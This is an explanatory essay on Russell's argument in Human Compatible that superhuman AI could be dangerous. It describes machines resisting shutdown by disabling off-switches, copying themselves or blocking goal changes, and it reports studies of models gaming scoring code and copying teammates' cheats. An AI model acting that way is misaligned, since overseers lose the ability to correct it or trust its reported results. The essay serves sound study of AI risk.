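# Why Superhuman AI Could Be Dangerous: The Argument of Chapter 5 of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

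## The standard model of AI and the gorilla problem

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-selling textbook in the field. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a book for general readers about what would happen if AI researchers achieved their long-standing goal of building machines at least as intelligent as people. He thinks people could lose control of their future if researchers achieve this goal with the current approach, and he proposes a different way to design the machines.

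Chapter 5, "Overly Intelligent AI" (pages 132–144 of the Viking edition), follows a chapter on how people might misuse AI and precedes one that answers sceptics. Russell argues that machines more intelligent than people would be dangerous if people kept building AI the way they do now. He starts with a general worry, which he calls the gorilla problem, and spends the rest of the chapter looking for reasons behind it.

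### What Russell means by intelligence

The chapter depends on a definition from the start of *Human Compatible*. Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions "can be expected to achieve" its objectives (p. 9), which are whatever its makers built it to achieve or maximise. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees and depends only on behaviour. Russell's simplest example is the bacterium *E. coli* (pp. 14–15), which swims straight for longer when it senses rising glucose and tumbles more when it senses falling glucose. It is slightly intelligent in this sense because its actions tend to get it what it needs, given what it has sensed.

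"Expected" here means that an agent unsure of the outcome weighs each possible result by its probability. A 20 percent chance of $10 has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2, and a 5 percent chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, so the second bet is better (p. 22). The general rule replaces dollars with utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome. A rational agent chooses the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. An agent can act rationally without doing this arithmetic, as when an eyelid shuts before a finger reaches the eye (p. 25).

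Machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and let it run. Russell calls this the standard model (p. 10) and finds it well beyond AI: control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit. In the formula, people write U and the machine does the maximising.

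The definition of intelligence does not restrict what U may contain, so a machine can become more intelligent without becoming more useful to people. To distinguish the two, Russell adds a second definition, under which a machine is *beneficial* to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve our objectives (p. 11).

### The gorilla problem

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have little future beyond what humans allow. Russell's gorilla problem is the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" (p. 132) in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. This question is broader than survival, since gorillas in a well-run reserve are safe but have neither supremacy nor autonomy.

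The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already drawn the comparison five years earlier, in the preface to his *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people owe their dominant position to somewhat cleverer brains, and that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of humanity would depend on a machine superintelligence. The book summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page repeats the passage and adds that humans, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move. The gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans became. Russell likewise observes that people have some say over AI, as they would not over a visit from aliens (p. 3). His version leaves more room for a good outcome than Bostrom's, because he asks whether humans can keep control rather than saying that their fate would depend on the machines.

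Russell traces this worry (pp. 133–135) to Richard Thornton, editor of a religious journal, who attacked mechanical calculators in 1847 and wondered whether they might one day plan how to fix their own defects. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is set in a country that destroyed its machines after a civil war. One side had argued that people were breeding their own successors and would gradually sink to the rank of beasts, while the other held that machines were only extra limbs. Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture in Manchester and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In a BBC radio lecture the same year, he considered switching off the machines' power at strategic moments, but thought that humans would feel humbled even then.

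The shared reasoning is short:

1. Humans control other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines may become substantially more intelligent than humans.
3. So human control would no longer be assured.

The conclusion is only that humans have no guarantee of staying in control of machines more intelligent than they are. It does not predict a takeover or explain how one would happen. Russell himself calls the fears behind Butler's story and Turing's remarks "inchoate" and grants only that a takeover is logically possible. If that were all anyone had to go on, he writes, the one plausible response would be to curtail research (p. 135). An engineer persuaded by the gorilla comparison would still not know what to build differently. Russell's own diagnosis, that people will give machines objectives that leave out things they care about, comes later in the chapter.

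Russell was cautious about dates for the second premise. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate with the Harvard psychologist, he was reasonably confident of superhuman AI only by the end of the century. Developers now give shorter timelines. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

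### Culture, numbers and intelligence

The first premise is easier to attack. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives figures that a critic could use. In early human prehistory, it took about a million years for productive capacity to grow enough to feed another million people. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Brains did not improve at anything like that rate, but the population grew, along with its stock of tools and knowledge. So perhaps humans dominate gorillas through numbers and accumulated culture, and a single human alone in the forest would not be dominant.

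Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives a technological version of the objection, arguing that people make new tools with an enormous collection of existing tools and then add each new one to it. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that greater-than-human intelligences already exist because organised groups achieve what no individual could. On this view, one brilliant machine would be in much the same position as one brilliant person.

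There are two replies, and the second is stronger. The first is Bostrom's view that rather small changes in the brain allowed humans to start accumulating culture. The second is that gorillas have had just as long and have accumulated very little. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form, which is that intelligence gave humans control with the help of many people and a great deal of time.

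The other reply is that a machine would not have to start from nothing. Russell suggests that a machine could read all 150 million books ever written in a few hours, and that its owners could run *n* copies of it, connected in the same way as any *n* people who together can put an astronaut on the Moon or run a country (p. 94). A machine could therefore copy the culture and numbers that gorillas could never borrow from humans. Russell allows that testing a cancer drug on an animal would still take weeks, whoever the scientist is, unless someone has built an accurate enough simulation (p. 97). Such delays would not make the machine any easier to control.

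Naam's point about groups can also support the opposite conclusion. In the 2020 debate, Russell borrowed an example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who treats the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system. In this comparison, the industry is more capable than any person in it, pursues a badly chosen objective, and has outwitted everyone else for a century despite warnings. Pinker had a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Pinker's explanation is probably the better account of why emissions rose, but powerful organisations are still hard to overrule even if he is right.

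Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. In *Human Compatible* (p. 148) and a 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, then, people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them, and a machine likewise would not need to be ahead on every dimension to end up in charge.

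This seems right as a reply to Kelly, but it leaves open which dimensions matter for control. One candidate is the ability to learn from others and pass on what is learned, the ability with which the culture objection began.

### Whether a more intelligent machine would want control

Pinker's main objection in the Future of Life Institute debate was that comparisons with animals confuse intelligence with dominance. The two occur together in humans, he argued, because natural selection produced both through competition for mates and scarce resources. A machine that people design has no such history. The ability to reach a goal is separate from the content of the goal, so greater ability does not by itself create a wish to rule.

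Russell does not dispute this. He replied that he knew of no serious thinker who attributed the danger to a will to dominance. He argues that a machine with an incomplete objective will work against people without any ill will, and that resources and continued operation are useful for almost any objective. Each of those claims needs its own argument, and the gorilla comparison provides neither, so Pinker's objection succeeds against the comparison taken alone.

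This helps his case less than it might seem to, though. People who clear a forest for farmland have no ambition to govern gorillas, but the gorillas still lose their home.

Russell has since added a reply to Pinker. In an interview with CNN (2023), he said that nobody knows whether systems trained on human text have internal goals, but that the people who wrote the text had purposes, and a system trained to imitate them would naturally end up with similar ones. If so, machines could acquire the traits that evolution combined in humans through their training data, and Pinker's contrast between evolved creatures and designed artefacts would be much weaker. This is a conjecture about what training produces, and it fits awkwardly with the standard model because nobody would have specified those goals.

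### Bans, pauses and limits

If greater intelligence is itself the danger, the obvious remedy is to ban AI, as the Erewhonians banned machines. Russell dislikes this idea (pp. 135–136), and his first reason is economic. If AI raised everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today (pp. 98–99). He expects the prospect of that much money to override any philosopher's objections.

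A ban would also be hard to write. Progress towards general-purpose AI comes largely from people posing and solving mathematical problems on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. A ban couldn't exempt harmless applications either, because work on game playing, medical diagnosis or travel planning often produces methods that apply more generally.

The economic argument shows that a ban would meet fierce resistance, but not that it would be a mistake. The argument about whiteboards is much weaker now, because training the strongest models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find far more easily than an idea. Russell describes a precedent for a ban in his next chapter (pp. 155–156). Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and more than fifty countries later prohibited heritable changes to the human genome.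 He doubted that the lesson applied to AI, because altering the germline is an identifiable process that needs special equipment, but training a frontier model is now rather similar in both respects.

Russell's position has changed. Even in the book he reports telling a workshop in 2018 that, if superintelligent AI were certain to arrive within a decade, he would urge developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build a system that only answers questions (p. 162). By 2020 he expected "very strong restrictions on further development" if nobody could work out how to prevent disaster. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there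 was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. He described this as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense.

That description is partly right, since in 2019 he was arguing against ending research altogether. But he also wrote that nobody could reasonably expect a ban to be enforceable (p. 136), and the 2025 statement makes little sense unless a ban can be enforced.

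OpenAI's leaders have changed their position in a similar way. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave reasons for continuing that were much like those in Russell's chapter: the benefits were tremendous, the cost of building superintelligence fell every year, and stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime. By September 2026 Pachocki was arguing that laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. OpenAI has since written that confidence in safety must increasingly determine the pace of progress.

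OpenAI has also suggested an international body that could slow AI development, The Decoder reported, a few days after its rival Anthropic called for the option to pause. This proposal directly answers the gorilla problem as Russell posed it. It does not address the first premise, but tries to delay the second by controlling how quickly machines become more intelligent than people.

Any such limit needs a measure, and Mink complained that Pachocki's plan had too few specifics. Russell defines intelligence as success at achieving objectives, so a measure is hard to choose. A laboratory could keep its training runs under an agreed size and still find other ways to improve that success.

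## The King Midas problem: objectives that leave something out

Russell thinks people have known for thousands of years why better AI might be a bad thing (p. 136). In the Greek myth, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell's King Midas problem (p. 137) is the danger that a machine achieves exactly the objective people gave it, when that objective leaves out things they care about. The cause is value misalignment, a mismatch between a machine's objective and what people want, which can do harm even when nothing malfunctions.

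Russell takes the diagnosis from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected many of his contemporaries' belief that machines would always remain under their makers' control because nothing could come out of them that their makers had not put in. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried about similar machines in fields where the score and the real purpose could differ. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points in a way that sacrificed the nation's survival. A bottle factory set to maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realized he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people should check that they have given a machine the purpose they actually want, and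 not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener meant this advice for machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot intervene in time. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he explained that people usually get what they want by comparing the results so far with what they hoped for, and turning back if necessary. A badly stated wish is most dangerous when nobody can inspect the results until the end. Fail-safe devices help only against dangers that someone has already recognised. Wiener added that badly stated purposes had done little harm in the past because people lacked the technical power to carry them out thoroughly. Russell quotes this passage and thinks that this protection is rapidly ending (pp. 137–138).

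### Russell's cases

In Russell's best-known example, people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible (p. 138). Within hours it has read the biomedical literature and identified millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everyone, the fastest way to find a cure. Another machine, asked to reverse ocean acidification, develops a catalyst that works very well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Russell chose noble objectives so that nobody could blame the outcome on greed. Both stories assume that the machine can act on the whole world before anyone stops it, which is a strong assumption for a research tool.

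The drive to the airport shows how people normally fix a bad objective (p. 140). A self-driving car that takes "as fast as possible" literally reaches 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the limit. After enough additions, it drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Russell accepts that patching works for driving, because the errors are local and most of them show up in simulators or road tests. People would have no simulator and no second attempt for a superintelligent machine with a global impact. How far this is true depends partly on how they deploy it, since an owner who started it on small jobs would still learn something.

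Russell expects real objectives to be more ordinary, such as profit, engagement, scores on happiness surveys or lower energy use (p. 139). A machine can improve these figures in two ways. It can change people's circumstances, which is expensive, or change what they expect and want. The second way is much easier for a machine that spends hours a day with people and controls much of what they read and watch. To cut energy use, for example, it might gradually persuade them to have fewer children. This kind of manipulation would be harder to detect than the tumours, because people whose preferences a machine has changed may be content with the result, and a survey would then record a success.

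### Why a stronger optimiser does more harm

An optimiser will push anything its objective omits to an extreme if doing so raises its score on the objective even slightly. Suppose, for example, that a machine splits ten units of a resource between the speed *s* and the comfort *c* of a journey. People value the result at ln *s* + ln *c*, so each extra unit of either is worth less to them than the one before, but the machine maximises only *s*.

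| Speed *s* | Comfort *c* | Value to people, ln *s* + ln *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A machine that starts from (2, 8) helps people at first, and anyone who tested it only as far as (5, 5) would conclude that the objective was fine. Beyond that point it does harm, and the harm grows the further it can reduce comfort. A weak machine that cannot get comfort below 1 leaves people with a value of 2.20, while one that can reach 0.01 leaves them with −2.30. In the last step, the machine gains 0.09 units of speed, worth less than 0.01 to people, and removes comfort worth 2.30 to them.

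Experiments have produced the same pattern. Pan and colleagues found in a 2022 study, quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), that more capable agents often earned more of the reward their designers had specified but less of the true reward. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once they passed a threshold of capability.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

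Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), working at Russell's centre in Berkeley, proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people care about, and people's utility *U* is continuous and rises with each of them. A state *s* is feasible if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where the constraint C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's objective includes fewer than *L* of these attributes, and it is continuous and rises with each one it includes. The machine keeps changing the world, through feasible states, until this objective reaches its upper limit, or increases the objective indefinitely if there is no limit.

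Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's objective is at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

A floor may be quite tolerable, so this result alone does not establish serious harm. The second theorem gives a condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily severe. Suppose that, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* to people form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. Then for any incomplete objective of this kind, any attribute it omits and any *u*, however low, setting that attribute's floor low enough ensures that full optimisation leaves people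 at *u* or worse. If compactness fails, a machine can maximise at least one incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

The ten-unit example meets these conditions if speed and comfort are measured by their logarithms. A floor on comfort below about 0.101 units then lets people's utility fall below zero. If people instead valued *s* + *c*, with no diminishing returns, compactness would fail and every split would be worth ten.

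Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked through an example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the objective contained only the first two, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not when the loss occurs. It also assumes that lowering any omitted attribute frees something the machine can use. This is doubtful for much of what people value, since a machine built to cure cancer, for example, gains nothing by burning paintings.

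The result changes if the machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, because each gain on its objective is then a gain for people. But it is hard to tell a machine to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. People can also revise the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this yields steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing, if each new objective covers what people currently care about most, and if the machine changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Their result is a mathematical form of Wiener's feedback condition. The machine must also let people revise the objective, which is the subject of the next part of Russell's chapter.

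In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much information about people's true preferences a fixed objective must contain to keep a very capable machine safe, if the objective scores only outcomes. The designer must list many safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable. The minimum is therefore roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of outcomes listed. For a coding agent, they estimated that specifying one outcome would take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. In their model, catastrophe requires competence, because a robot that acts at random falls over and does no harm. They also proved that a machine can do better than acting at random if its designers limit its optimisation by the right amount.

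Their main bound treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so when the machine learns that one outcome is terrible, it learns nothing about similar ones. They relaxed this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argued that the number of bits would still be prohibitive. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and a machine that has read most of what people have written could probably generalise much better.

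### Perverse instantiation and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom had called this kind of failure perverse instantiation in *Superintelligence*. A machine satisfies the criteria of its final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal. For example, a machine asked to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that this definition covers too much. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it gave a human player a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing. Its designers had not intended that move, but they were delighted by it. Russell's version avoids this problem because it depends on what the solution damages, not on whether anyone foresaw it. AlphaGo's move harmed nobody, while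 the car at 180 miles per hour is dangerous even though any passenger could have predicted its speed.

Bostrom (2012) makes a more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, and a brilliant one might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that has no room for complex goals, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but does not depend on it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine could be intelligent but lack whatever it takes to fully grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and motivate anyone who does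 grasp them.

Russell's argument needs much less:

1. People cannot put everything they care about into an objective.
2. A machine built on the standard model optimises the objective it has.
3. A sufficiently capable machine can gain on that objective by sacrificing something it omits.
4. If the effects are global, people may have no chance to correct the objective afterwards.
5. So the machine may do enormous harm by succeeding.

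The argument depends on incomplete specification, and none of its steps requires a bizarre goal. The second step does use part of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence does not automatically repair an incomplete objective. That claim is much easier to accept than the possibility of a superintelligence whose goal is to count sand. The full thesis would not help Russell much, because it concerns which machines are possible, and Bostrom says that a possible combination of intelligence and goals need not be easy to build. Russell needs a reason to expect bad objectives in practice, and the first step provides one.

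### Would a capable machine know better?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the cancer story is out of date. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad concludes that crude objectives would be dangerous if people had to write them into machines as formulas, but that we can't assume superintelligent machines will have this problem when existing models already understand instructions much better.

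He also argues that only some kinds of misalignment would be catastrophic. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a machine that places far too little value on what happens to people, or so much value on something else that it outweighs what happens to them.

The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from being trained to pursue it. In the expected-utility formula, knowledge of people improves the machine's predictions (P) but leaves its utility function (U) unchanged. Bostrom made the same point about the smiles: the machine's goal would be to produce them, "not to do what the programmers meant". Thorstad's test cannot distinguish understanding from trained goals, because he typed the objective into a chat. GPT-4o had been trained to give answers that people rated highly, not to maximise cancer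 cures, and people would rate a refusal to give everyone tumours highly.

Thorstad is right that people are unlikely to instruct a machine as in the cancer example. But developers train models on measurable signals, such as ratings and passed tests, and these can leave out things people care about, just as a written instruction can.

### Evidence from reward hacking

Understanding the purpose of a task does not always stop capable models from cheating on it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that several developers' models had exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Scoring well without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The models showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when METR asked them about it.

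How a model is trained appears to affect whether it cheats. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, compared two models trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The model trained with a weak grader learned to cheat, and the one trained with a strong grader did not. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited flaws in tasks that involved using tools. Rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GPT-4o, the model that Thorstad questioned, had a rate of 0.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the rate was only 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is related to R1-Zero but did not have the same reinforcement learning. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive and does not infer any general effect of scale.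 That caution seems wise, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved more of the tasks than GPT-4o (88.5 percent against 79.5 percent) and never cheated.

The largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 percent among those that saw only honest work.

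Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. But in networks of 256 agents, no agents cheated on the second problem.

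These results count against Thorstad's inference from understanding to behaviour, because the agents could see the rule. They fit the King Midas problem less neatly, because people had stated what they cared about and the fault lay in an automatic check that did not test for it. The agents were also not trained during the experiments, so they were responding to context. Vaid thinks they read the "accepted" label as permission, and also that a teammate's code may simply have shown them how to pass.

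The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar but less controlled case. An agent working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. Other agents then found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception in Vaid's data. It never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. So a model can understand a rule and follow it even when breaking it would benefit the model. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

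None of this harm comes close to the cancer story. A coding agent that returns the expected wrong answer spoils one program, and Marklund and colleagues agree that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually fix a flaw once they find it. Thorstad could accept every result above and still deny that anyone has seen a machine give human life so little weight. But Russell would also expect machines with little scope to do little harm, as with the weak machine that could not push comfort below 1. Stronger evidence for Thorstad would be a series of increasingly capable models that keep to such rules even when they could gain by breaking them, and Claude Opus 5.5 is one example.

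## Instrumental goals: why a coffee-fetching machine would resist being switched off

A bad objective would be much less dangerous if people could stop the machine and correct it. Turing suggested switching off the power at strategic moments. Russell thinks this may not be possible, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (p. 141).

### The coffee argument

Suppose people build a machine to fetch coffee. The argument runs as follows:

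1. The machine has a definite objective, which is to fetch the coffee.
2. It will fail if someone switches it off before it finishes.
3. If it is sufficiently intelligent, it will know this.
4. It can disable its off-switch, and doing so costs it less than the risk of shutdown.
5. So it will disable the switch.

The argument needs the fourth step, though Russell leaves it unstated. A machine that could not reach its switch, or could reach it only by spilling the coffee, would have no reason to try to disable it. The other steps do not require the goal to be fetching coffee. Russell says the same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, and to "more or less any definite objective" (p. 141).

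Survival is an instrumental goal in this case, one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Nobody has to build it in, so Russell considers Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, completely unnecessary. His reply to Pinker depends on this argument. If a machine's objective conflicts with what people want, the result is the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills four of the five astronauts on its ship to protect the mission. The fifth switches HAL off, but Russell thinks a superintelligent HAL would have won.

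Some arithmetic shows when the fourth step holds. Suppose fetching the coffee has a value of 1 for the machine, there is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch it off first, and the delay from disabling the switch reduces the value by 0.01. The expected value is 0.95 if the machine leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables the switch. Its designers might then add a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch, which would lower the second figure to 0.89.

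| Version | Chance of shutdown | Disable the switch | Leave it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Disable |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| Penalty of 0.1, higher risk | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Disable |

The machine disables the switch whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, exceeds what the machine loses by disabling it, including the penalty. With the penalty in place, this happens once the chance of shutdown passes 0.11. It also happens at the original 0.05 chance if the task is worth 10, because the machine then scores 9.89 by disabling the switch and 9.50 by leaving it alone. The penalty therefore fails when people are most likely to use the switch, or when the task is most valuable.

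A penalty of 1 would be enough in the coffee case, because the machine can never gain more than 1 by staying on. But the designers would still have to define what counts as disabling the switch. The machine might copy itself to another computer or persuade its owner not to press the switch, and if the penalty didn't cover both, the machine's objective would still be incomplete.

### Money, computing power and conflict with people

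Russell extends the argument to money, which a machine might seek without being greedy, because money is useful for so many purposes (pp. 141–142). In the film *Transcendence*, a machine running a dead man's uploaded mind first copies itself onto millions of computers so that nobody can switch it off. It then makes a fortune on the stock market and spends it on a larger computer and on research. Russell counts computing power, algorithms and knowledge as instrumental goals too. He adds in a note that the character's final goal seems to be a reunion with his wife, and concludes that the instrumental goals are the same whatever the final goal is.

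Russell writes that the machine's acquisition of resources will continue without limit and that this "seems to create inevitable conflict with humans" (p. 142). This step is weaker than the coffee argument. Suppose the coffee machine still has a 1 percent chance of failing for other reasons, and each unit of resources halves that chance. The first unit adds 0.005 to its expected score, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth about 0.0006. If the effort of acquiring each unit lowers the score by 0.001, the machine stops after three units, but if that effort doesn't lower the score at all, it never stops.

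A machine would therefore acquire resources without limit only if its objective is open-ended, such as maximising profit, or if using more resources doesn't count against its objective. Both are plausible, since companies do pursue profit, and harm to other people is the kind of thing an incomplete objective leaves out. But whether there is a conflict still depends on the objective, so it is too strong to call conflict "inevitable".

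### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergence

Russell credits the notion of instrumental goals to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives*, posted online in 2007 and published in 2008, describes several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems will try to improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and come to act roughly like rational economic agents. He also argued that almost all such agents will protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Russell can skip most of this argument because, under the standard model, people build the machine as an optimiser from the start.

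Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so helps with many of their goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is more cautious than Russell's "more or less any definite objective". Bostrom also derives a goal of survival only for agents whose final goals extend some way into the future and that could still do something to advance them.

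He thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals matters even more than survival. If a program can copy itself, the loss of one copy matters little as long as another with the same goals keeps running. But if someone changes the goals, nothing may be left working towards the old ones. He allows for exceptions in which an agent would change its own goals, such as adopting the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

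Goal preservation is directly relevant to Russell's problem, although he does not list it in this part of the chapter. If a machine left its off-switch intact but blocked changes to its objective, people could correct it only by turning it off and starting again.

### LeCun's objections

In 2019 Russell debated this on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who had led the company's AI research. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just made Pinker's point about intelligence and dominance in an article. Russell replied with a toy decision problem in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. The optimal policy is to press the button, because pressing it carries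 no penalty and any risk of shutdown lowers the machine's expected reward.

LeCun answered that the machine would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true, so the argument applies only while a task is unfinished, but the task of maximising profit never ends. He also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms to the objective later. If the safeguards failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources.

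Russell replied that people already put wrong objectives into powerful systems. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier, and Russell asked why it would have stopped if the objective had been right. The example also supports LeCun, because Facebook did correct its mistake. But Facebook's algorithms did not understand people and so could not resist the change. A machine that protected its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom describe, would have a reason to prevent LeCun's later additions.

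Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, because they might retaliate and an omnipotent robot could instead put a force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection works against stories of murderous robots, but his robot would still stop people from switching it off, which is the conclusion of the coffee argument.

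The online essay *Fetch The Coffee!* makes a better version of LeCun's case. It argues that a robot able to follow this instruction without special programming must work out whose coffee to fetch, how much, and whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It would be strange if the robot got all of this right and then concluded that killing someone on the way was fine. One commenter replied that such a robot's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that the danger would come from how it pursued that objective. This disagreement is much like the one over Thorstad's cancer question.

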